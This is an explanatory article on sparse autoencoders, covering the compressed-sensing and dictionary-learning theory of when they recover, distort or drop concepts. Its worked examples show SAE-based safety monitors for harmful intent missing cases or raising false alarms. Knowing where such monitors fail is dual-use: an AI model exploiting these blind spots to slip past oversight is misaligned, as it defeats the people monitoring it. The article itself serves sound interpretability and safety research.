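# How sparse autoencoders can distort or drop the concepts they are meant to isolate

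## What a sparse autoencoder does and where it sits in a safety pipeline

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. Those signals are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, meaning a property that a person would recognise, such as French text or harmful intent. If so, an engineer can watch for a concept while the model runs, or strengthen or weaken it.

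*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the method to 1990s neuroscience, when researchers broke natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and found that the patterns matched the behaviour of cells in the visual cortex. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to language models with billions of parameters. SAEs are now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

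### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for SAE experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

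Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tested whether each neuron, a single number computed inside a layer, carries one concept. They studied seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and more than 100 properties of text. In middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to French or to program code. In early layers many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to a large collection of unrelated word sequences. A sum of three such neurons could pick out one particular compound word almost perfectly, even though no single neuron held that information.

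That pattern suggests looking at combinations of neurons, which correspond to directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts add in this way in an image network. The network's vector for a picture of an elephant plus its vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to its vector for a picture of both, even though adding the pixels of the first two pictures does not give the third.

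A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that they used superposition when the underlying variables were sparse, meaning rarely active.

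*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a network stores two factors in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Factors are the true variables in a model where the truth is known. Here each is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The positive part of h gives the first factor, and the positive part of −h gives the second. This is wrong only when both factors are active, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is active. This method recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each factor's variance, about 99% when p is 1%. A linear method recovers at most 50%, however rare the factors are. Factors that are rarely active can therefore share a number with little error, but only if the method for recovering them has a nonlinear step, as an SAE's encoder does.

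Both hypotheses are unproven. Some concepts do not lie along a single direction; researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie at right angles to each other but are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both concepts even though their directions don't overlap.

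### From activation to code and back

Write x for the activation. An SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

e = x − x̂

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a bias a, and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result is the code z, which has one value per latent. The set of nonzero latents is the code's support. The decoder is linear, and the columns of its matrix D form the dictionary. Each column is an atom, the direction belonging to one latent. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's value, then sums the results and adds a bias b to produce the reconstruction x̂. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, or error term, e.

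An SAE's width is its number of latents, which usually far exceeds the number of entries in x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The experimenter chooses the width, so it does not measure how many concepts the model has.

Training adjusts E, D and the biases over a large body of text to minimise a loss with two parts:

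loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. L0 itself gives no usable gradient for training, and the four common types of SAE differ mainly in how they get around this:

- L1 SAEs use the ordinary ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and penalise the sum of the latent values.
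- TopK SAEs keep the k largest encoder outputs for each input, zero the rest, and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the n × k largest outputs across a batch of n inputs, so that k is only an average; after training a fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty is known to push latents' values below what a faithful reconstruction needs, because it penalizes the size of a value as well as whether the latent is active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an underlying conflict between removing false positives and preserving true values. A latent's encoder output is often slightly positive when its concept is absent, and with a plain ReLU the only way to zero that output is to lower the bias, which also lowers every true value.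 A separate threshold removes this conflict. TopK is rigid in a different way, since it uses the same number of latents on every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed that rule, and its SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

In a small example, activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, with atoms (1, 0) for chemistry, (0, 1) for harmful intent and (−0.6, −0.8) for French text. Each row of E equals the matching atom, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation x = (3, 1) contains a lot of chemistry and some harmful intent.

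The encoder gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first latent, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the second, and −2.6 − 0.5 = −3.1 for the third. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the code is (2.5, 0.5, 0), with two active latents. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5) and the error term is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1 and an L1 penalty, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.

The next examples use the same atoms, with encoder biases at zero, and change only the sparsity rule. A JumpReLU SAE with all thresholds at 0.5 returns the code (3, 1, 0) and reconstructs x exactly. A TopK SAE with k = 1 returns (3, 0, 0), so its reconstruction is (3, 0) and the harmful intent is left entirely in the error term. If a BatchTopK SAE with k = 1 processes x together with a fainter activation, such as (0.4, 0.2), it uses both of its permitted latents on x and none on the fainter one.

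### Monitoring and steering

While a language model processes a prompt, a monitor built on an SAE copies the activation at a chosen layer and token position and runs the encoder on it. The monitor then compares the value of one latent with a threshold, or feeds many latents to a trained classifier. If the result is high enough, it raises an alarm, and the operator can halt the output, log the case or call in a person. Barez and colleagues sketch a more elaborate version for a model that a user has tricked into explaining how to build a bomb. In their version, a second model inspects how latents for explosives and for particular chemicals influence one another, and stops the output when it finds a dangerous chain.

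Suppose the alarm threshold for harmful intent in the small example is 0.3. The L1 code triggers the alarm and the TopK code does not, even though both codes use the same activation and dictionary.

Somebody also has to decide which latent stands for harmful intent, usually from a short description of the texts that activate it. These descriptions can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated grader gave the explanation "stop" a high score.

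Steering uses the decoder as well. The engineer encodes the activation, raises, lowers or zeroes one latent, decodes, and writes the result back into the model, which carries on from there. There is a choice about the error term. If the engineer adds e back, everything cancels except the edit, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the atom of the edited latent, zᵢ its old value and zᵢ′ its new one. Zeroing harmful intent in the L1 example then gives (3, 0.5). Half of the harmful component survives, because the shrunken latent never accounted for it. If the engineer drops e, the result is (2.5, 0). The harmful component is gone, but so is some of the chemistry, which nobody meant to touch.

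Hope for both uses rests partly on large-scale demonstrations. Anthropic researchers trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and reported latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Setting some of these latents to fixed values changed the model's output in the expected way. Shi and colleagues note that the examples were selected successes, with strengths tuned by hand, and that the demonstrations did not measure performance on a monitoring task.

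Information can be lost or changed at four points along these routes. The dictionary may have no atom for a concept, or an atom that blends two, and no later step can correct the resulting reading. The encoder may encode an activation incorrectly even when the right atom exists. In a synthetic test by Bal (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, some latents whose atoms matched a known direction never activated when the corresponding factor was present. The code may divide one concept among several latents, so a monitor that reads only one of them misses cases. The error term holds whatever the SAE left out. A monitor that reads only the code has no access to it, while a steering system either passes it on unedited or deletes it.

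### Probes, precision and recall

The main alternative to using an SAE latent as a detector is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier with a weight for every entry of x, plus a constant. A probe detects only what somebody thought to label, whereas an SAE trains without labels and may reveal concepts that nobody had listed.

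A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k inputs. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it for neurons, and researchers now apply it to SAE latents. With k = 1, it tests whether one latent is enough to do the classification. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as classifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a classifier to each latent separately and recorded the best score.

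A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and a monitor flags 25, of which 15 are harmful. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt tends to raise recall and lower precision. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 67% here.

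Gurnee and colleagues explain that low precision with high recall suggests that the detector responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the target was French.

Probes can also mislead. If the training set for "politician" contrasts politicians' names with random words, the probe may learn "person" instead. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activation, since many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a French-text neuron, the prediction loss rose by 8% in their smallest model and by 0.2% in their largest.

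### The missing ground truth

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, and without one, nobody can check whether an SAE has found the right directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give this as their reason for using toy models. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are right either. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible activation, and would reveal no structure.

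The evidence on distortion therefore comes from mathematics, synthetic data and downstream tests. A proof shows what must happen if activations follow a stated model, for instance when a sparse code is guaranteed to match the true factors. In synthetic experiments, researchers choose the factors and their directions, generate activations from them, train an SAE, and compare its atoms and codes with the true directions and factors. Both kinds of result apply to real models only to the extent that real activations resemble the assumed ones, which is uncertain. Models trained to play chess or Othello partly address this problem, because their activations come from a trained network and the state of the board is known.

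Downstream tests do not need the list. They measure whether a monitor catches labelled harmful prompts, or whether an edit changes the target behaviour without affecting others. These tests are closest to what a safety engineer cares about, but they are poor at locating faults. If a monitor misses a harmful prompt, the engineer cannot tell from that result alone whether the dictionary lacked the concept, the encoder represented the activation incorrectly, or somebody picked the wrong latent.

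## When a sparse code reveals the true factors if the dictionary is known

Even with a complete list of a model's true directions, we would still have to find which of them an activation contains and in what amounts. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem, was developed for signals and images, such as MRI scans reconstructed from few measurements. Klindt and colleagues base their case for sparse coding of network activations on compressed sensing. If a network stores its factors linearly and only a few are active at a time, the theory gives the conditions under which they can be recovered.

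Write y for the activation, which has d entries, and z for the vector of n true factors. The columns of the matrix W are the factors' directions, each of length one. Then

y = Wz

and at most k entries of z are nonzero. W plays the part that D plays in an SAE, except that W is the truth and D is an estimate of it. The solver knows y and W and has to find z.

### Many codes fit, few are sparse

Because n exceeds d, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Wv = 0. Adding any multiple of such a v to z leaves y unchanged, so infinitely many codes fit each activation.

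The earlier example with three atoms in two dimensions shows the difficulty. Its atoms were (1, 0) for chemistry, (0, 1) for harmful intent and (−0.6, −0.8) for French text, and v = (0.6, 0.8, 1) satisfies Wv = 0. The activation (3, 1) therefore fits the code (3 + 0.6t, 1 + 0.8t, t) for every number t. Three of these codes use only two atoms: (3, 1, 0), (2.25, 0, −1.25) and (0, −3, −5). Read literally, (2.25, 0, −1.25) means some chemistry, a negative amount of French and no harmful intent. Most SAEs forbid negative values, which leaves only (3, 1, 0) of these three. But adding an atom at (0.8, 0.6) would make the choice ambiguous again, since (3, 1) is also 1.67 times the chemistry atom plus 1.67 times the new one.

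Every activation has at most one k-sparse code exactly when W maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero. If two different k-sparse codes, z and z′, give the same activation, then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ is a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, if W maps some nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, we can split its nonzero entries into two groups of at most k and flip the signs in one group. This gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

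*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states this condition using the spark of W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Every k-sparse code is unique when the spark exceeds 2k. The three-atom dictionary has a spark of 3, so only codes with a single atom are guaranteed to be unique. A matrix with random Gaussian entries has the largest possible spark, d + 1, so in 2,304 dimensions every code with up to 1,152 active atoms is unique.

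Knowing that the sparsest code is unique is of limited use, though, because it doesn't provide a way to find that code. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and computing the spark is at least as hard. Checking every possible support is infeasible because there are about 10¹⁴⁶ ways to choose 50 atoms out of 16,384.

### Three ways to find the code

Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzero entries with the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, and finds the code z with the smallest ‖z‖₁ among those that satisfy Wz = y. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The L1 norm produces zeros because shrinking an entry by a given amount reduces the norm equally however small the entry already is, so small entries that add little to the fit are set to zero. A squared penalty barely falls when a small entry is removed, so it leaves many of them in the code.

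Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the code one atom at a time. At each step it scores every atom by its inner product with the residual, the part of y not yet explained, and adds the atom with the largest absolute score. It then refits the values of all chosen atoms by least squares and computes a new residual. For the activation (3, 1), chemistry scores 3, harmful intent 1 and French text −2.6, so OMP picks chemistry. The residual is now (0, 1) and the scores are 0, 1 and −0.8, so OMP picks harmful intent and stops with the code (3, 1, 0). French text scored −2.6 at first only because its atom overlaps with the other two, and its score fell to 0 once OMP had chosen both of them.

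Iterative thresholding updates the coefficients of all atoms at once. It starts from a code of zeros. Each step computes the residual's inner product with every atom, adds a fraction of each result to the code, and then shrinks all values towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero. Repeating this solves a version of the L1 problem that trades fit against sparsity, much like the loss of an L1 SAE with the dictionary held fixed. ISTA is the standard form, and FISTA is a faster one. Iterative hard thresholding instead keeps the k largest values at each step and does not shrink them.

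These methods can give different codes. If negative values are allowed, basis pursuit decodes (3, 1) as (2.25, 0, −1.25), because the absolute values in that code sum to 3.5, compared with 4 for OMP's code. The values of y and W alone do not determine which code is the true one.

### Coherence, and what it covers at the scale of an SAE

The simplest guarantee uses mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. If z has fewer than

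(1 + 1/μ)/2

nonzero entries, then z is the only code that sparse, and both OMP and basis pursuit find it. In the three-atom example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers codes with one atom and no more.

To see why OMP succeeds under this condition, let M be the largest absolute value in z. The atom with that value scores at least M(1 − μ(k − 1)), since each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce its score by at most μM. An atom outside the support scores at most Mμk. The first pick is therefore correct whenever 1 − μ(k − 1) > μk, which rearranges to the bound above, and the same reasoning applies to each later residual. Tropp's *Greed is Good* extends this kind of result to a wider class of dictionaries by replacing the overlap of the single worst pair with cumulative coherence, the total overlap between one atom and several others.

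Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when there are more atoms than dimensions. The Welch bound puts it at no less than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has activations with 2,304 entries, and its SAEs commonly have a width of 16,384. The bound then gives a coherence of at least 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active atoms, but many SAEs use 50 to 100. With 26 active atoms, the best-placed true atom scores at least 0.517M and a false one at most 0.502M. With 50, those limits become 0.05M and 0.97M, so the argument no longer rules out a false atom scoring higher than every true one.

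Even 26 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes the best dictionary that geometry allows. If the atoms pointed in random directions, the largest overlap among the 134 million pairs at this size would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover only four active atoms.

Recovery can succeed even when a code fails this test, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all of them work against recovery. In an experiment in a review by Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, a random matrix with 100 rows and 200 columns had a coherence of 0.424, so the bound guaranteed recovery only for codes with one nonzero entry. OMP and basis pursuit both recovered randomly generated codes with up to 26 nonzero entries.

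### The restricted isometry property and noise

Coherence looks only at pairs of atoms. The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns larger sets. Define δₛ as the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖v‖²

holds for every vector v with at most s nonzero entries. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, W cannot send a nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so k-sparse codes are unique. A small δ₂ₖ gives more than that: two different codes then produce activations about as far apart as the codes themselves, and a little noise cannot turn one into the other.

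Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, turned this into a theorem about noisy data. Suppose y = Wz + e, where the error e has length at most ε. Basis pursuit now looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce y to within ε. If δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, its answer ẑ satisfies

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Cε

where C is about 8.82 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5 and about 10.47 when it is 1/4. Without noise, recovery is exact.

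The proof studies the difference h = ẑ − z. Both codes reproduce y to within ε, so ‖Wh‖ is at most 2ε. Since ẑ has the smaller L1 norm, the absolute values of h's entries sum to no more outside the support of z than inside it. That makes h nearly sparse, and for nearly sparse vectors RIP bounds ‖h‖ by a constant multiple of ‖Wh‖, and therefore of ε. No method could do fundamentally better, because even a solver given the correct support would make an error of about ε.

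*Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that recovery with an incoherent dictionary is also stable under noise, though the sparsity requirement is stricter. For basis pursuit, k has to be below (1 + 1/μ)/4, which at the Gemma size means at most 13 active atoms. With ten, the error in the code is at most about 4ε. OMP is also guaranteed to find exactly the right support, but only if the smallest true nonzero value is large enough compared with the noise, which in the ten-atom case means above about 3.2ε. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a concept that is present but faint.

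### Random dictionaries and the phase transition

The main advantage of RIP is that its guarantee grows faster with the number of dimensions, d. Coherence arguments cover on the order of √d active atoms. For a random Gaussian matrix, Candes and colleagues report that their condition holds with overwhelming probability up to order d/log(n/d), which is far more when d is large. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that no other set of equally many measurements would generally allow much higher accuracy than random ones.

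At the size of a real SAE, however, the theorem's constants are too strict for a random dictionary. A typical set of s random atoms stretches the squared length of some codes by a factor of about (1 + √(s/d))². With k = 50 active atoms in 2,304 dimensions, δ₁₅₀ is at least 0.58 and δ₂₀₀ at least 0.68, so δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ is at least 2.6, above the theorem's limit of 2. A later version requires only that δ₂ₖ be below √2 − 1, about 0.41, but a typical set of 100 random atoms already gives 0.46. Neither version therefore covers a random dictionary at an L0 of 50, although the scaling is far better than that of coherence.

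Experiments give a more useful number. As k rises, recovery tends to go from nearly certain to nearly impossible over a narrow range, which researchers call a phase transition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, varied the number of factors, the number active and the number of dimensions in synthetic data. They found the transition near

d = 2k ln(n/k)

This formula gives about 23 nonzero entries for a 100 × 200 matrix, close to the 26 in the older experiment. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, it gives about 280, well above the usual L0. That is encouraging, but the estimate assumes that codes and directions are drawn at random, and it uses the SAE's width, 16,384, as the number of factors in the model.

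The same group also ran FISTA with the true W on problems with 50 to 10,000 factors. The recovered factors had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones. The correlation was still at least 0.83 on combinations of factors absent from the competing methods' training data. So superposition of this density does not prevent recovery when the dictionary is correct.

*Toy Models of Superposition* notes a parallel between these transitions and the abrupt changes in its small networks, but does not firmly link the two. Transitions in compressed sensing concern recovery of the whole code, while those in the networks concern single factors. The paper also uses compressed sensing theory as an upper bound on what a network layer can recover. A layer is a much weaker decoder than basis pursuit, so if basis pursuit cannot recover the factors from d dimensions, the next layer cannot either.

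### The cost of reading linearly

Basis pursuit, OMP and iterative thresholding are all nonlinear, because the value they give one atom depends on what else the activation contains. A linear probe makes no such adjustment. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that y = Wz. Linear accessibility means that each factor i also has a probe vector bᵢ for which

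|bᵢ · y − zᵢ| < ε

for every k-sparse code with values between −1 and 1.

For nonlinear recovery, on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough. For linear recovery, Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. In both cases the number of factors can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but linear recovery allows fewer of them to be active together.

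The k² arises because interference adds up. A probe for one factor picks up a little of every other active factor. To keep the total below ε with k factors active, a simple construction keeps each contribution below ε/k. Random directions with overlaps that small need on the order of log n/(ε/k)² dimensions, which is k² log n/ε². Most of this requirement remains even with better probes. If d is too small, some probe must interfere with at least 2k other factors by more than ε/k each. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so activating the corresponding factors together pushes the error above ε. Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to each probe barely raises the number of factors a layer can hold. This is relevant to SAE encoders, which have the same form.

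For a million factors with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical activation size, 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two. Both figures come from formulas with the constant in front set to one, so they show how the required number of dimensions grows and are not thresholds. With the constant of 2 from the group's experiments, 920 becomes about 1,840, which is still below 4,096.

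The linear figure is for the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asked how many dimensions suffice when the directions are random and the decoder only has to succeed on one fixed support with high probability. Contributions with random signs largely cancel, so the number falls to order k log n. Without noise, the sufficient condition is

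d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p)

where p is the permitted chance of failure. This brings linear reading closer to nonlinear recovery on paper than in practice. Suppose every active factor has the value 1 and a threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive, so that ε is 0.5. For a million factors, 100 active and a 1% chance of failure, the condition requires about 15,300 dimensions. For 16,384 factors in 2,304 dimensions it covers 19 active ones. Vompa's simulations suggest that such estimates are fairly tight when failures are rare.

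The errors beyond that point are mostly false alarms. With 50 random atoms active in 2,304 dimensions, the interference on any inactive atom has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and about six of the 16,334 inactive atoms would cross the threshold of 0.5. With 100 active, about 130 inactive atoms would cross it, which is more than the number of active atoms. These figures apply to probes that point along the atoms, but a trained probe can do better.

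It is not settled which regime language models are in. A factor has to be linearly accessible for the next layer to use it in a single step, so a model would have to keep its superposition light enough for probes to read. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery over several layers, so they could store factors more densely than any probe can read. Vompa calls the link between this theory and real language models speculative.

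### The premises, tested on language models

The guarantees rest on four premises:

- Each activation is a sum of at most k atoms, with k small compared with d.
- The atoms overlap little, in pairs and in larger sets.
- Whatever the sum leaves out is small.
- The solver knows W.

Nobody has measured how many factors are active in a language model, since the number of latents an SAE activates (its L0) reflects a choice made in training. The factors are unlikely to be exactly sparse, but the theory does not require that. Candes and colleagues proved a second bound with an added term for the values beyond the k largest, proportional to the sum of those values divided by √k. The premise therefore holds well enough if values fall off quickly. In Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba language model, Vompa found a few very large values followed by a steep decline, whereas an image model had a flatter distribution.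 A steep decline favours matching pursuit, which removes the largest contributions first. When Vompa replaced Qwen's activations with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.04 with a matching-pursuit encoder and by 0.10 with a TopK encoder. This evidence is partly circular, because the values came from SAEs, which produce sparse codes whether or not the true factors are sparse.

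The assumption that dictionary atoms overlap little looks doubtful. Related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. This overlap helps a decoder when the concepts occur together, as they usually do, but misleads it on a phrase like "Christmas in July". Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that learned dictionaries also often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because a latent that cannot go negative needs a partner for the other direction. One such pair pushes coherence close to 1, and the coherence guarantee then covers at most one active atom. The practical harm may be smaller than this limit suggests, because a nonnegative code is unlikely to use both atoms of a pair at once.

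Nobody can check RIP on every set of atoms, so Nelson and colleagues measured an approximate version on sets that matter in practice. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and a k of 40 on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For each input, they took the 80 atoms with the strongest encoder outputs and measured how unevenly that set stretches codes. A score of zero would mean the atoms were at right angles to each other, and random atoms would score about 0.10. A TopK SAE scored 0.18. So atoms that respond to the same input overlap more than random ones do, and even random ones at this size fail the published RIP conditions.

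The noise is far too large for the theorem to help. On activations scaled to length one, the same TopK SAE had a squared reconstruction error of 0.166, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.41. Multiplying by 8.82 gives a permitted error of 3.6 in a code whose length is about 1, so the bound excludes almost nothing. Some of the reconstruction error comes from faults in the learned dictionary and the encoder, so the true W might leave less, though nobody knows how much less.

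The last premise is false for every language model, since researchers don't know the dictionary and have to learn it from the activations. Nelson and colleagues found that both the learned dictionary and the codes computed with it changed from one training run to another. They trained TopK SAEs repeatedly on the same Pythia activations, changing only the random seed, and matched the atoms of each pair of runs by similarity. The matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical directions. They then ran OMP on the same inputs with each dictionary, which removed the SAEs' own encoders from the comparison. On average, only 35% of the atoms that appeared in either code for an input appeared in both.

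## When the dictionary itself has to be learned

An SAE starts training with random atoms and is given only activations, so it has to learn the dictionary and the codes together. Two runs can produce different results for three reasons. More than one dictionary may fit the data equally well. The data may determine the dictionary but allow several codes for the same activation. Or only one combination of dictionary and codes may fit, but training may fail to find it. Most theorems address one of these problems under assumptions that rule out the others. For example, a proof that the dictionary is unique doesn't show that an SAE has found it.

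Reordering a dictionary's atoms makes no real difference, and neither does doubling an atom's length while halving the values that multiply it. A dictionary is identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one answer apart from changes like these.

### How sparse data can determine a dictionary

If each activation contains exactly one of n factors, every activation lies on one of n lines through the origin, one per factor. To reconstruct these activations, a dictionary that has n atoms and uses one at a time needs an atom on each line, so its atoms have the same directions as the factors.

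Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extended this argument to k active factors. Activations with the same k active factors lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Given enough of them, any other dictionary that represents each activation with at most k atoms must contain k atoms that span the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then identify single atoms. In three or more dimensions, for example, the plane for chemistry and harmful intent meets the plane for chemistry and French text along the chemistry line.

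The theorem requires W to give different activations for different k-sparse codes, as with a known dictionary. It also requires the data to include k + 1 randomly drawn codes for every possible set of k active factors. With 16,384 factors and 50 active, this second condition calls for about 10¹⁴⁸ activations, whereas SAEs typically train on hundreds of millions to billions.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows, however, that a small fraction of the possible supports can be enough, provided that the supports containing a given factor have only that factor in common. If we arrange 16 factors in a 4 × 4 grid, the four rows and four columns meet this condition, so eight supports are enough instead of all 1,820 possible ones, though each of the eight still needs more than 5,000 samples.

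Their result also holds when the data are noisy, with errors in the recovered atoms at most proportional to the noise, and when the dictionary is somewhat too large. In the grid example, each surplus atom means one fewer true atom is guaranteed to be recovered. A dictionary with fewer atoms than factors cannot fit such data closely, and the SAEs in use probably have fewer atoms than a language model has concepts.

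In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) needed far fewer samples because they made stronger assumptions. Their model has as many factors as dimensions, and each factor switches on at random, independently of the rest. Each factor's values across all samples form a row, as do the values of each activation entry. Because W is square and invertible, every factor row is a mixture of the activation rows. Mixing two factor rows produces more nonzero values than either has alone, since independent sparse factors are seldom active on the same samples. The factor rows are therefore the sparsest mixtures of the activation rows.

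The dictionary is then unique given on the order of n log n samples. Spielman and his co-authors also used the argument to develop an algorithm, which they believed was the first efficient one with a proven guarantee. It handles up to about √n active factors and needs on the order of n² log² n samples. The method does not work under superposition, because when there are more factors than dimensions, mixtures of the activation rows generally don't include the factor rows.

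### Two factors that always occur together

All of these results require factors to appear in varied combinations. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) for chemistry and (0, 1) for harmful intent, and the two are always active together in the training data, with harmful intent at a third of the value of chemistry. Every activation would then lie along (3, 1), and a single atom in that direction would fit the data perfectly with one active latent instead of two.

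The problem remains even if the ratio varies. A rival dictionary could have the atoms (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), if we ignore their lengths. The point (3, 1) is then 3 times the first atom plus 2.5 times the second. In general, a text with f₁ of chemistry and f₂ of harmful intent gets the values f₁ and f₂ + 0.5f₁, which are never negative. The rival has the same number of atoms, the same L0 and no reconstruction error, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish it from the true dictionary.

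The two dictionaries differ on a text about chemistry with no harmful intent, which gives the activation (3, 0). The true dictionary describes it with one atom, while the rival needs two, with values 3 and 1.5, so a monitor that reads the rival's second latent raises a false alarm. Because of the extra atom, even one such text in the training data would in principle favour the true dictionary. If such texts are rare, though, they barely affect the average loss.

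### A uniqueness theorem for dictionaries of different sizes

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same limit on how many are active. Nobody knows either number for a language model, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) allowed both to vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

Their premise is that every activation is exactly Wz, where W has n atoms and z has at most k nonzero values, none of them negative. W must also satisfy the lower half of the RIP inequality, so that it never shrinks a 2k-sparse code by more than a fixed factor. Now take a rival dictionary that has m atoms, uses at most q of them at once, satisfies the same kind of condition and reproduces every activation exactly. The rival must be W itself, up to reordering, if any one of the following holds:

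- m = n and q = k
- q < k
- m < n and q < 2k

It follows that no such rival can have a lower limit on active atoms than the original, and that a rival with even one atom fewer must, on some input, use at least twice as many active atoms as the original. To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each original atom to the rival atoms needed to rebuild it. They then show that each original atom can be matched to a different rival atom among its links, so the rival cannot be smaller. The theorem does not rule out a larger rival with the same limit k, which matters for very wide SAEs.

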